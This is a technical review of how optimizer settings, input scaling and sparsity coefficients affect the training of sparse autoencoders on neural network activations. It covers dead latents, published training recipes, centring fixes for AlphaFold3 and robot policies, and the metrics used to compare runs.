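# Optimizer settings and hyperparameter sensitivity of sparse autoencoders

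## What is trained, and which settings control the training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network trained on the internal activity of another, larger network, usually a language model. At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The SAE approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for picking directions from it until the sum is close to the original vector.

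Sparse autoencoders are trained on a network's activations because the individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the text) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap somewhat. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, a method that returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions will return too few. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to use a dictionary with more directions than the space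 has dimensions.

Dictionary learning is older than SAEs. Conventional methods search for the right weights separately for every input, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this does not scale to modern language models. An SAE replaces the search with a single quick computation. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs partly because a powerful search might recover features that the language model itself cannot use.

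Researchers use a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for concepts inside a model, monitor for them, and steer the model by changing their strength. The SAE's hidden units are called latents, a deliberately neutral term, because a latent need not match any feature of the model. Whether the learned dictionary is usable depends partly on the training settings. Bad settings can make latents collapse, duplicate one another or stop firing.

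### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector of $d$ numbers, and let $n$ be the width of the SAE, meaning its number of latents. The basic version, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

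The first equation is the encoder. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Its row $w_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, and the dot product of $w_i$ with the input measures how far the input points in that direction. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ holds $d$ learned offsets, which the encoder first subtracts from the input and the decoder adds back at the end. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one further offset per latent. The result for each latent is its pre-activation, $a_i$. ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero, giving the $n$ latent activations $z$. Latent $i$ fires on a token when $z_i$ is above zero.

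The second equation is the decoder. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and its column $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent adds to the output when it fires. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Nearly all the parameters are in the two matrices. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per activation vector, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 50 million weights. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

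Training minimises a loss, which for the basic version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared difference between input and output; its average over tokens is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. The sum is used because the real target, the number of latents that fire, is flat almost everywhere in the parameters and so has no useful gradient.

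The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of latent activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a single latent that should output 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 1/2$, so the trained latent outputs half the true value even though $z = 1$ would give perfect reconstruction. The penalty can also fall without making the activations sparser, because halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each latent's term in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

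### Five rules for which latents fire

Most later designs keep the encoder and decoder and change the rule that decides which latents fire.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: a latent fires when its pre-activation is above zero, and the penalty pushes activations towards zero during training.
- Gated: one path decides whether the latent fires and a second path sets how strongly, with the L1 penalty acting only on the first.
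- TopK: the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations on each token fire, and all others output zero.
- BatchTopK: over a batch of $B$ tokens the $B \times k$ largest activations survive, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.
- JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold and fires when its pre-activation exceeds it, under a penalty on the number of firing latents.

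BatchTopK needs a different rule after training, because otherwise the latents that fire on a token would depend on the other tokens in its batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) uses a single global threshold, computed by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches.

JumpReLU has a different difficulty. A slight change to a threshold leaves the loss unchanged for almost every token, so the ordinary gradient for the threshold is zero. The loss averaged over all data does change smoothly, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) estimates that slope from the tokens whose pre-activations fall inside a narrow window around the threshold. The width of the window, called the bandwidth, is another hyperparameter. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

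### Settings of the objective and settings of the optimizer

Width, $\lambda$ and $k$ define the objective that training minimises, so even a perfect optimizer would return a different dictionary for each choice. Learning rate, warmup, decay, batch size, number of tokens and the optimizer's internal constants determine how close a run of finite length gets to a minimum, and which of many possible minima it approaches.

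The two groups are easy to confuse, partly because published tuning advice tends to cover the first. Barez and colleagues tabulate what needs tuning in each of the five designs, listing $\lambda$ or $k$, plus the bandwidth and starting threshold for JumpReLU. The table omits the learning rate, though all five designs need one.

Settings in the training objective also transfer poorly between setups. Bussmann and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small with coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008, to match TopK dictionaries with 16, 32 and 64 active latents. For the same three targets on Gemma 2 2B, they used 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. Input scale also matters. Multiplying every activation vector by 10 increases the squared error a hundredfold but an L1 penalty only tenfold, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty a tenth of its previous weight relative to the error. Templeton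 and colleagues therefore warn that their coefficient is meaningful only with their method of normalising activations.

A few settings are hard to classify as either optimizer settings or part of the design. The JumpReLU bandwidth changes only the estimate of the loss's gradient, not the loss itself. Batch size is an optimizer setting in four of the designs, but in BatchTopK it is also part of the firing rule, since BatchTopK with a batch of one token is the same as TopK.

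### What Adam does with a gradient

Adam, the optimizer of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, is the one that Bricken, Gao and Bussmann and their colleagues all used. At step $t$ the training code computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss, averaged over a batch of tokens. For every parameter $\theta$ separately, Adam then updates two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

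The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how long each average remembers. At the customary 0.9 and 0.999 the memories are roughly ten steps and a thousand steps. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides out the shortfall (the bias correction) before it changes the parameter:

$$\hat{m}_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat{v}_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\epsilon}.$$

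Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The optimizer state consists of two extra numbers, $m$ and $v$, for every parameter.

Because the update divides $\hat{m}_t$ by $\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$, multiplying all gradients by 100 leaves the step unchanged, provided that $\epsilon$ is small compared with $\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$. The ratio is usually at most 1 in absolute value, so the learning rate $\alpha$ is an approximate ceiling on how far any single parameter moves in one step. The ratio and the step both shrink when successive gradients differ in sign. Kingma and Ba give one exception to this ceiling, which is a parameter whose gradient has been zero at every step until the current one. This case is unusual in most networks, but it is close to the normal condition of a rare latent in an SAE.

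The remaining optimizer settings mostly say how $\alpha$ changes over the run and how good each gradient is. Warmup raises the learning rate from near zero over the first stretch of training, while the running averages still rest on few gradients. Decay lowers it towards the end, so that the parameters settle instead of jittering around a minimum. (Some recipes also warm up $\lambda$, raising the sparsity penalty gradually. That is a schedule on the objective, and it has nothing to do with the learning rate except the name.)

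Batch size is the number of tokens used to compute each gradient, and a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient. Token count is the total amount of training data, and dividing it by the batch size gives the number of steps. A billion tokens make about 244,000 steps at a batch size of 4,096 and about 7,600 at 131,072. Published work uses both batch sizes. If a learning rate is copied from the smaller-batch setup to the larger one and the token count stays the same, it is applied over 1/32 as many updates.

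### Latents that do not fire do not learn

Everything so far would apply to any small network. What sets SAE training apart shows up in the gradient of the loss for a single token. With $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the input that the reconstruction missed, the gradients for latent $i$ in the basic design are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} (\lambda - 2\,d_i\cdot r)\,(x-b_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } z_i > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

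If the latent did not fire on the token, $z_i$ is zero, and so are the token's gradients for both of the latent's directions.

Only a few latents fire on any token, so most parameters learn from a small fraction of the data. If 32 latents fire per token, the average latent in a dictionary of 32,768 fires once in 1,024 tokens, or four times in a batch of 4,096. In a dictionary of 16.8 million, it fires once in about 524,000 tokens, so even with batches of 131,072 tokens it receives a gradient in only about one batch in four. The typical latent fires less often than the average, because a few latents account for a large share of the firing. In their JumpReLU work, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, but seventy such latents would account for at least seven of the active latents on an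 average token.

In the extreme case, a latent is dead, meaning it has stopped firing over a long stretch of data. Dead latents tend to stay dead. In the basic design, a latent's pre-activation depends on the input, the latent's own encoder direction and offset, and the shared offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. Once the leftover momentum in Adam's averages has faded, a dead latent's own parameters stop changing, and only a drift in $b_{\text{pre}}$ can make it fire again. With TopK, a latent can also start firing again when its competitors' pre-activations fall.

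Barez and colleagues list three causes of dead latents: the latent's starting direction is in a region with few activation vectors, the sparsity penalty is too strong early in training, or other latents already represent the common patterns. A high learning rate may also be a cause.

A large share of latents can die during training. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% at 16 million latents with two changes. They initialized each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss, an extra term that trains dead latents to reconstruct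 what the live ones missed and so gives them a gradient they would otherwise not get. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used a cruder method, resampling, which periodically resets the encoder weights of dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

Papers define dead latents differently, so comparing their counts requires care. Barez and colleagues suggest that a latent with a firing rate below 0.01% may count as dead, which is a thousand times looser than a threshold of once in 10 million tokens. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model, reported no dead latents. However, more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, so they would be dead by the looser standard.

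### L0, the frontier, and when to stop

The two most basic measures of a finished SAE are its reconstruction error and its L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. In TopK and BatchTopK, $k$ fixes L0 during training. In the designs with a penalty, L0 depends on the training outcome, so one tries several values of $\lambda$ to find the one that gives the desired L0.

At a given width, allowing more latents to fire almost always lowers the reconstruction error, so a lower error alone is weak evidence that a run went well. Runs can be compared fairly only at equal L0. Sweeping $\lambda$ or $k$ and plotting error against L0 shows the reconstruction–sparsity frontier, which is the lowest error reached at each L0. A better optimizer setting moves a run closer to the frontier for its width, or lowers the known frontier. Width must also stay fixed in these comparisons. Gao and colleagues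 note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active latent, by having a direction for each possible input, but would explain nothing.

Researchers decide when to stop training in one of two ways. One is to train to convergence, fixing the width $n$ and continuing until the loss stops falling. Gao and colleagues write the resulting loss as $L(N)$. The other is to train to a compute budget, written $L(C)$, fixing the amount of computation and choosing width and training length together to minimize the loss. With the input dimension and the other settings held constant, computation grows with the number of latents times the number of steps, so within a budget a wider dictionary means a shorter run. Templeton and colleagues used this second method to choose the training length of their 34-million-latent dictionary.

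Gao and colleagues call the budget method "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Budget rules come from language models, where the goal is accurate prediction and a lower loss is plainly better. SAEs are trained to produce useful latents, and a wider dictionary reaches a lower error more easily whether or not its latents are any good. The objection seems right for anyone who wants to interpret the latents. But training to convergence takes more compute as width grows, and they did not have enough to do it for their own 16-million-latent run. They suggest a compromise between the two methods as the practical ideal.

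Convergence is also a loose standard. Gao and colleagues stop training when the loss is within a small tolerance, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for their JumpReLU comparisons, trained on 8 billion tokens and judged convergence by inspecting the training curves. A rare latent could still be improving when training stops while barely affecting the total loss, because it contributes to so few tokens.

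The best optimizer settings also depend on the stopping rule. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best one for a compute budget, so a published learning rate is hard to reuse without knowing which stopping rule it was tuned for.

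## Starting settings from published recipes, and the data scaling they assume

Most people who train an SAE start from published settings, most of which originated at three laboratories. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, contains a full recipe for the ReLU design, and *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains one for JumpReLU. The 2024 recipe replaced the one Bricken and colleagues used, which at large widths often gave a higher loss, many dead latents or many near-duplicates. The older recipe is therefore a poor starting point today, and the table below omits it.

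OpenAI's settings come from Gao and colleagues. Google DeepMind has published settings for its gated and JumpReLU SAEs and for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor collection, for Gemma 3. The last row of the table is the worked example from *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a tutorial for the open-source training library SAELens. A dash means the recipe does not include that value.

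| Recipe | Learning rate | Schedule | β₁, β₂ | ε | Batch (tokens) | Training tokens | Gradient clipping | Input scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 (ReLU) | 5×10⁻⁵ | linear decay to zero over last 20% | 0.9, 0.999 | – | 2,048 or 4,096 | 0.4–0.8 billion | norm 1 | average length √d |
| Anthropic, January 2025 (JumpReLU) | 2×10⁻⁴ | linear decay to zero over last 20% | 0.9, 0.999 | – | 32,768 | from scaling laws | norm 1 | average length √d |
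| Gao and colleagues (TopK) | swept at small widths, then extrapolated | constant | 0.9, 0.999 | 6.25×10⁻¹⁰ | 131,072 | varies; 40 billion at 16 million latents | GPT-4 runs only | every vector to length 1 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (gated) | 3×10⁻⁴ | 1,000-step warmup, repeated after each resampling | 0, 0.999 | – | 4,096 | 1.2–1.6 billion | – | –; error divided by d |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (JumpReLU) | 7×10⁻⁵ | 1,000-step warmup | 0, 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | 4,096 | 8 billion | – | mean squared length 1 |
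| Gemma Scope 1 and 2 (JumpReLU) | 7×10⁻⁵ | 1,000-step warmup | 0, 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | 4,096 | 4–16 billion (first release) | – | mean squared length 1 |
| SAELens example (ReLU) | 5×10⁻⁵ | decay over last 20% | library default | library default | 4,096 | 0.12 billion | library default | average length √d |

The rows are not all independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The SAELens example has the same learning rate, decay and λ as Anthropic's April 2024 recipe and was presumably copied from it, but it uses a one-layer model and trains for 30,000 steps instead of 200,000. The Google DeepMind rows come from one team, which took its β₁ of 0 from a February 2024 Anthropic note and found it slightly better than the usual value. However, Anthropic's own April recipe uses 0.9.

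Anthropic also warns that it did not test every choice separately and asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Its two learning rates are defaults that it adjusts using scaling laws (trends fitted to smaller runs).

EleutherAI's library, sparsify, has no row because its default learning rate is a formula. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library's documentation, gives a rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. McDougall and colleagues used 7×10⁻⁵ for every run, at widths from about 16,000 to a million. Over that range, the sparsify formula would reduce the rate by a factor of eight. Both policies can be close to optimal only if the results barely depend on the learning rate.

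Sparsify measures batch size in sequences rather than tokens. One of its example commands uses a batch size of 1. With 2,048-token sequences and eight accumulated batches, each update uses 16,384 tokens per GPU.

### Input scale, loss convention and λ

The last column of the table matters most when someone copies settings from the others. Activation vectors can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers of one model, so every group that wants to reuse λ first rescales the data to a standard size. Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average vector length is √d. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU recipes also use one constant, but set the mean squared length to 1. OpenAI rescales each vector separately, subtracting the average of its coordinates and then scaling it to length 1.

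Scaling all vectors by a single constant preserves their relative lengths, so a vector ten times the usual length can contribute a hundred times the usual squared error and have a disproportionate influence on the dictionary. OpenAI's method gives every token equal weight, and Gao and colleagues think its main effect is to reduce the influence of the first tokens in a text. Google DeepMind partly addresses the same problem by excluding the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Adjusting λ cannot make these schemes equivalent, because they weight the tokens differently.

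λ can be converted between schemes that scale every input by a single constant. If the inputs grow by a factor $c$ and the decoder directions keep length one, the squared error grows by $c^2$, an L1 penalty grows by $c$, and a penalty on the number of active latents does not change. Keeping the same balance therefore requires multiplying λ by $c$ for an L1 penalty and by $c^2$ for a penalty on the count.

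Implementations also differ in whether they sum the squared error over the $d$ coordinates or average it. Averaging divides the error by $d$, so a λ chosen for the summed error must also be divided by $d$.

Together these conventions can change λ by a factor of thousands without changing the objective. Anthropic's April 2024 default is λ = 5, with the error summed over coordinates and inputs scaled to an average length of √d. For GPT-2 small ($d = 768$) with inputs of average length 1, the equivalent value is 5/√768, or about 0.18. If the code also averages the error over coordinates, it is 0.18/768, or about 0.00023.

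### What Adam cancels and what it does not

Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change Adam's step, so the code can either sum or average the loss over the tokens in a batch, and it can divide both the error and the penalty by $d$. Dividing only the error by $d$ multiplies the effective λ by $d$, which moves the minimum of the loss, and Adam doesn't correct for that.

This cancellation does not apply to gradient clipping, because the code compares the size of the gradient with a fixed limit before the Adam update. If the inputs shrink from average length √768 to 1, and λ shrinks to match, the gradients of the two weight matrices shrink by a factor of 768. A limit of 1 that previously clipped the gradient on many steps may then never clip it, so "clip at 1" is meaningful only with Anthropic's input scaling.

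The cancellation also fails when gradients are small enough for ε to matter. For a weight whose typical gradient, $\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$, is 10⁻⁶ at Anthropic's scale, Adam's step with an ε of 10⁻⁸ is 99% of its full size. After the same rescaling, the gradient is about 1.3×10⁻⁹ and the step falls to 12%. OpenAI's smaller ε would keep it at 68%.

Large batches also favor a small ε. If a latent fires on one token in a batch of 131,072, averaging divides that token's gradient by 131,072, compared with 4,096 in the smaller batches of other recipes. Gao and colleagues give this averaging as their reason for using a small ε. They lowered it further for some of their largest runs and found that its exact value mattered little once it was small enough.

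The right learning rate α depends on the scale of the parameters, since Adam moves each one by up to about α per step regardless of its size. With decoder directions of length one, rescaling the inputs leaves the best weight matrices unchanged, so the same α suits them. But the learned offsets are in the units of the data, so if the inputs are multiplied by $c$, the offsets must move $c$ times as far with steps of the same size. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate for $b_{\text{pre}}$ should in theory grow with the scale of the data, but they found that an extremely wide range worked about equally well. Their runs started $b_{\text{pre}}$ near the centre of the data, so it didn't have far to move.

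The starting length of the decoder directions also affects how large a learning rate is relative to the weights. OpenAI and the Gemma Scope team hold these directions at length one, so with $d = 768$ a typical weight is about 0.036, and a step of 7×10⁻⁵ changes it by 0.2%. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe lets the lengths vary and suggests starting them at about 0.1. A typical weight is then 0.0036, and a step of 5×10⁻⁵ changes it by 1.4%. Anthropic's learning rate is lower in the table, but at the start of training it is about seven times higher relative to the weights.

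### Google DeepMind's rescaled loss

Before Google DeepMind adopted input scaling for its JumpReLU work, it tried rescaling the loss. When it trained ReLU baselines to compare with its gated SAEs on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B, it divided the squared error by the average length of the input vectors so that settings would transfer better. Dividing by the length rather than its square suits an L1 penalty, because when the inputs grow by a factor of $c$, the divided error and the penalty both grow by $c$. The balance set by λ therefore stays the same, and Adam cancels the common factor.

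Google DeepMind then used learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00075 for these baselines. It used 0.0003 for every gated SAE and for the baseline on a one-layer model, whose learning rate it had swept. The rescaling alone does not explain the increase, because dividing the error by a constant changes the effective λ but not the size of Adam's steps. The team saw no noticeable difference in the reconstruction–sparsity frontier between 0.001 and 0.00075, and did not sweep the baseline rate further.

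Even with the rescaled loss, these settings did not work reliably throughout Gemma 7B. In SAEs with 196,608 latents, between 97% and 99.7% of latents were alive on the attention outputs of layer 6, but only 1% to 3% were alive on the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads and adds to) at layer 27. λ differed between the two sites, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it shows that scaling activations to a standard average length does not guarantee that most latents will be alive.

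### A constant offset and the AlphaFold3 failure

Two datasets whose vectors have the same average length can still differ in how much of that length comes from a component shared by every vector. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genome models. Every SAE had a width of 8,192 and a $k$ of 64, and was trained for 100,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096. For each model, they swept the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and kept the run with the lowest error. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on the molecular structure prediction model AlphaFold3.

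Their explanation begins before the first training step. Let μ be the average activation vector. With all offsets at zero, the pre-activation of latent $i$ splits into two parts:

$$a_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Only the second part depends on the input. If μ is large, a latent whose encoder direction points away from μ has a negative pre-activation on every input and never fires. A latent that points slightly towards μ can also die, because TopK selects the same few latents, the ones best aligned with μ, on every input.

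Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random encoder directions, the constant part varies between latents with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The responsive part varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, and the expected shares of latents that are dead at the start are

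$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is roughly the largest deviation, in standard deviations, expected in the evaluation data (4.26 for 100,000 inputs). For GPT-2, which has a γ below 1, the ReLU formula gives almost no dead latents. For AlphaFold3, which has a γ of about 15, the formulas give 39% dead from negative pre-activations alone and 98% once the TopK competition is included. Simon and colleagues measured 98%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial TopK death rate was 0.89.

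During training, dead latents that TopK did not select recover fairly soon. Those whose pre-activations are always negative can recover only as $b_{\text{pre}}$ approaches μ, which is slow because the offsets move at a fixed speed. In synthetic data with γ near 20, $b_{\text{pre}}$ had covered about 90% of the distance to μ after 2 million steps. With γ at 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after the same number of steps. OpenAI's auxiliary loss helped at moderate γ but did not speed up $b_{\text{pre}}$.

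The remedy is to start $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the centre of the data, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every input. On AlphaFold3, centring cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, a protein model, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary of 8,192 captured only 73. On synthetic data, centring also made the share of dead latents much less sensitive to the learning rate.

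Even with centred data, about 58% of latents were still dead after training on Evo1, a genome model. Four of its 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions can become active. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction removed the remaining dead latents.

In OpenAI's recipe, Gao and colleagues start $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median of a data sample, a central point that outliers affect little. The AlphaFold3 configuration that failed left out this step, so the result is not quite a failure of the recipe. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe and both Gemma Scope releases start their offsets at zero, so they are vulnerable to the same failure on data with a large γ. Anthropic's 2025 recipe sets each latent's encoder offset from a data sample so that all latents fire equally often at the start, which should give much of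 the same protection.

### A robot policy for which no λ worked

An offset can also lead to a poor choice of λ. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on robot policies, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They followed the Anthropic recipe: average length √d, decay over the last 20% of steps, clipping at 1, and offsets that start at zero. For most dictionaries, they tried several values of λ and kept the one that brought L0 closest to 50.

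This failed for π0.5, a policy running on a physical robot arm. All its activation vectors shared an offset that made up 88–95% of their length, and no λ gave an L0 near 50. Ahmed and colleagues then subtracted the mean vector before training. In the policy's backbone, the part that processes images and instructions, λ = 2 then gave an L0 of 39 on one task and 30 on the other. The SAEs left about 2% of the variance unexplained, and every latent was used.

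The mechanism probably differs from the one in AlphaFold3. An offset of 88–95% of the length corresponds to a γ of roughly 2 to 3, and at those values the ReLU formula predicts that only 1–8% of latents start out dead. A more likely problem is that many latents aligned with the offset fire on most tokens.

Whatever the mechanism, the problem seems to lie in the optimization, not the objective. Subtracting μ from the input is equivalent to adding suitable constants to each latent's encoder offset and to the decoder offset, so the uncentred SAE could have represented the same solution, but training did not find it when started at zero. The evidence is a brief account in an appendix, which gives no results for the values of λ that failed.

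Even after centring, one λ did not suit the whole policy. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, the same rule gave λ = 16 for one task and 12 for the other, six to eight times the backbone's value. On another policy, LingBot-VLA, a single λ gave very different sparsity across layers, so Ahmed and colleagues had to choose λ separately for each layer.

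## Measuring whether one setting beats another

A failed run is easy to spot when most latents are dead or no λ gives the L0 you want. Most choices of learning rate or batch size have milder effects, and researchers compare those runs on indirect measures because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. The most repeatable measures, such as reconstruction error, are only loosely related to whether the latents are useful, while those that track usefulness more closely are noisy.

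### Training loss at a fixed λ

The training loss requires no extra computation, and Anthropic used it to tune its April 2024 recipe. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic adopted a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it left the loss about the same and made the setup simpler. "Consistently" meant across several values of λ, several widths, language models of several sizes, and activations from both MLP layers and the residual stream.

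Anthropic doesn't report how much the loss varies between runs that differ only in their random seed, but that variation is probably well below 1%. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, two runs of one configuration differed by 0.000123 in explained variance, the share of the data's variance that the SAE reproduces. SAEs in that study explained roughly 80% of the variance and left 20% as error, so the relative difference between the two runs' errors was less than 0.1%.

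The rule only works at a fixed λ, because λ multiplies one term of the loss, so lowering it lowers the loss even if the dictionary gets no better. The loss can also barely change while the dictionary changes a lot. Anthropic has seen cases where training for twice as many steps with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. This can happen because a latent that fires at a hundredth of the usual strength adds 1 to L0 but almost nothing to either term of the loss.

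### Reconstruction error at matched L0

Anthropic's results show how much an unmatched L0 can distort a comparison. On MLP activations from a one-layer model, its SAEs with 131,072 latents had an L0 of 99.6 and a normalized error of 0.031 at λ = 2, and an L0 of 38.7 and an error of 0.066 at λ = 5. Between those two points, the error falls roughly as L0 to the power −0.82. On that curve, an optimizer change that only raised L0 by 10% would cut the error by 7–8%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better learning rate.

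The runs with a 30% lower L0 look different from this angle. If they lay near a similar curve, they would have about 25% less error than the other runs would have at the same L0, so a tie on training loss becomes a clear win. Anthropic's reaction was to treat comparisons that involve L0 with care, because L0 can be unstable. (Width changed along with the number of steps, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of either.)

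For designs that do not fix k, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders at several sparsity levels and interpolated linearly between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes. Interpolating between Anthropic's two points to estimate the error at an L0 of 64 gives 0.044 on logarithmic axes but 0.051 on ordinary ones, a 17% difference.

Another option is to steer L0 toward a target during training, as *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does for its ReLU and JumpReLU runs. Its controller tracks a smoothed L0 and changes λ by at most 0.03% per step, raising it when L0 is above the target and lowering it when L0 is below. Each run ends with its own λ, so training losses are no longer comparable across runs, and reconstruction error has to be compared instead.

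Runs with the same λ can end at different L0, so L0 still has to be matched when λ is fixed. Three of Goodfire's JumpReLU runs differed only in how the optimizer stored and rounded its running averages, yet they ended with L0 at 17, 70 and 86. This difference was not visible in the training loss.

### Language-model loss and dead latents

A different test puts the reconstruction back into the language model and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Papers often report the result as the fraction of loss recovered:

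$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{zero}}-\ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}}-\ell_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{model}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that the denominator becomes huge and almost any SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with that reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The difference $\ell_{\text{SAE}}-\ell_{\text{model}}$ avoids this problem because it doesn't use $\ell_{\text{zero}}$.

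The share of dead latents can also mislead, because it leaves out duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) counts the latents that are neither dead nor near-copies of another latent. One variant of the paper's dictionary-learning method, trained on the image model CLIP, had no dead latents, but 9,270 of its 12,288 were duplicates, so only about a quarter of the dictionary was usable.

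### Probing scores and their noise

Probing comes closer to measuring what people want from an SAE. A sparse probe picks the few latents that best separate two classes of text and trains a small classifier on them. If the classifier does well with so few latents, the SAE has presumably isolated the concept. The sae-probes benchmark repeats this over 113 yes-or-no tasks. Its scores are often given as AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

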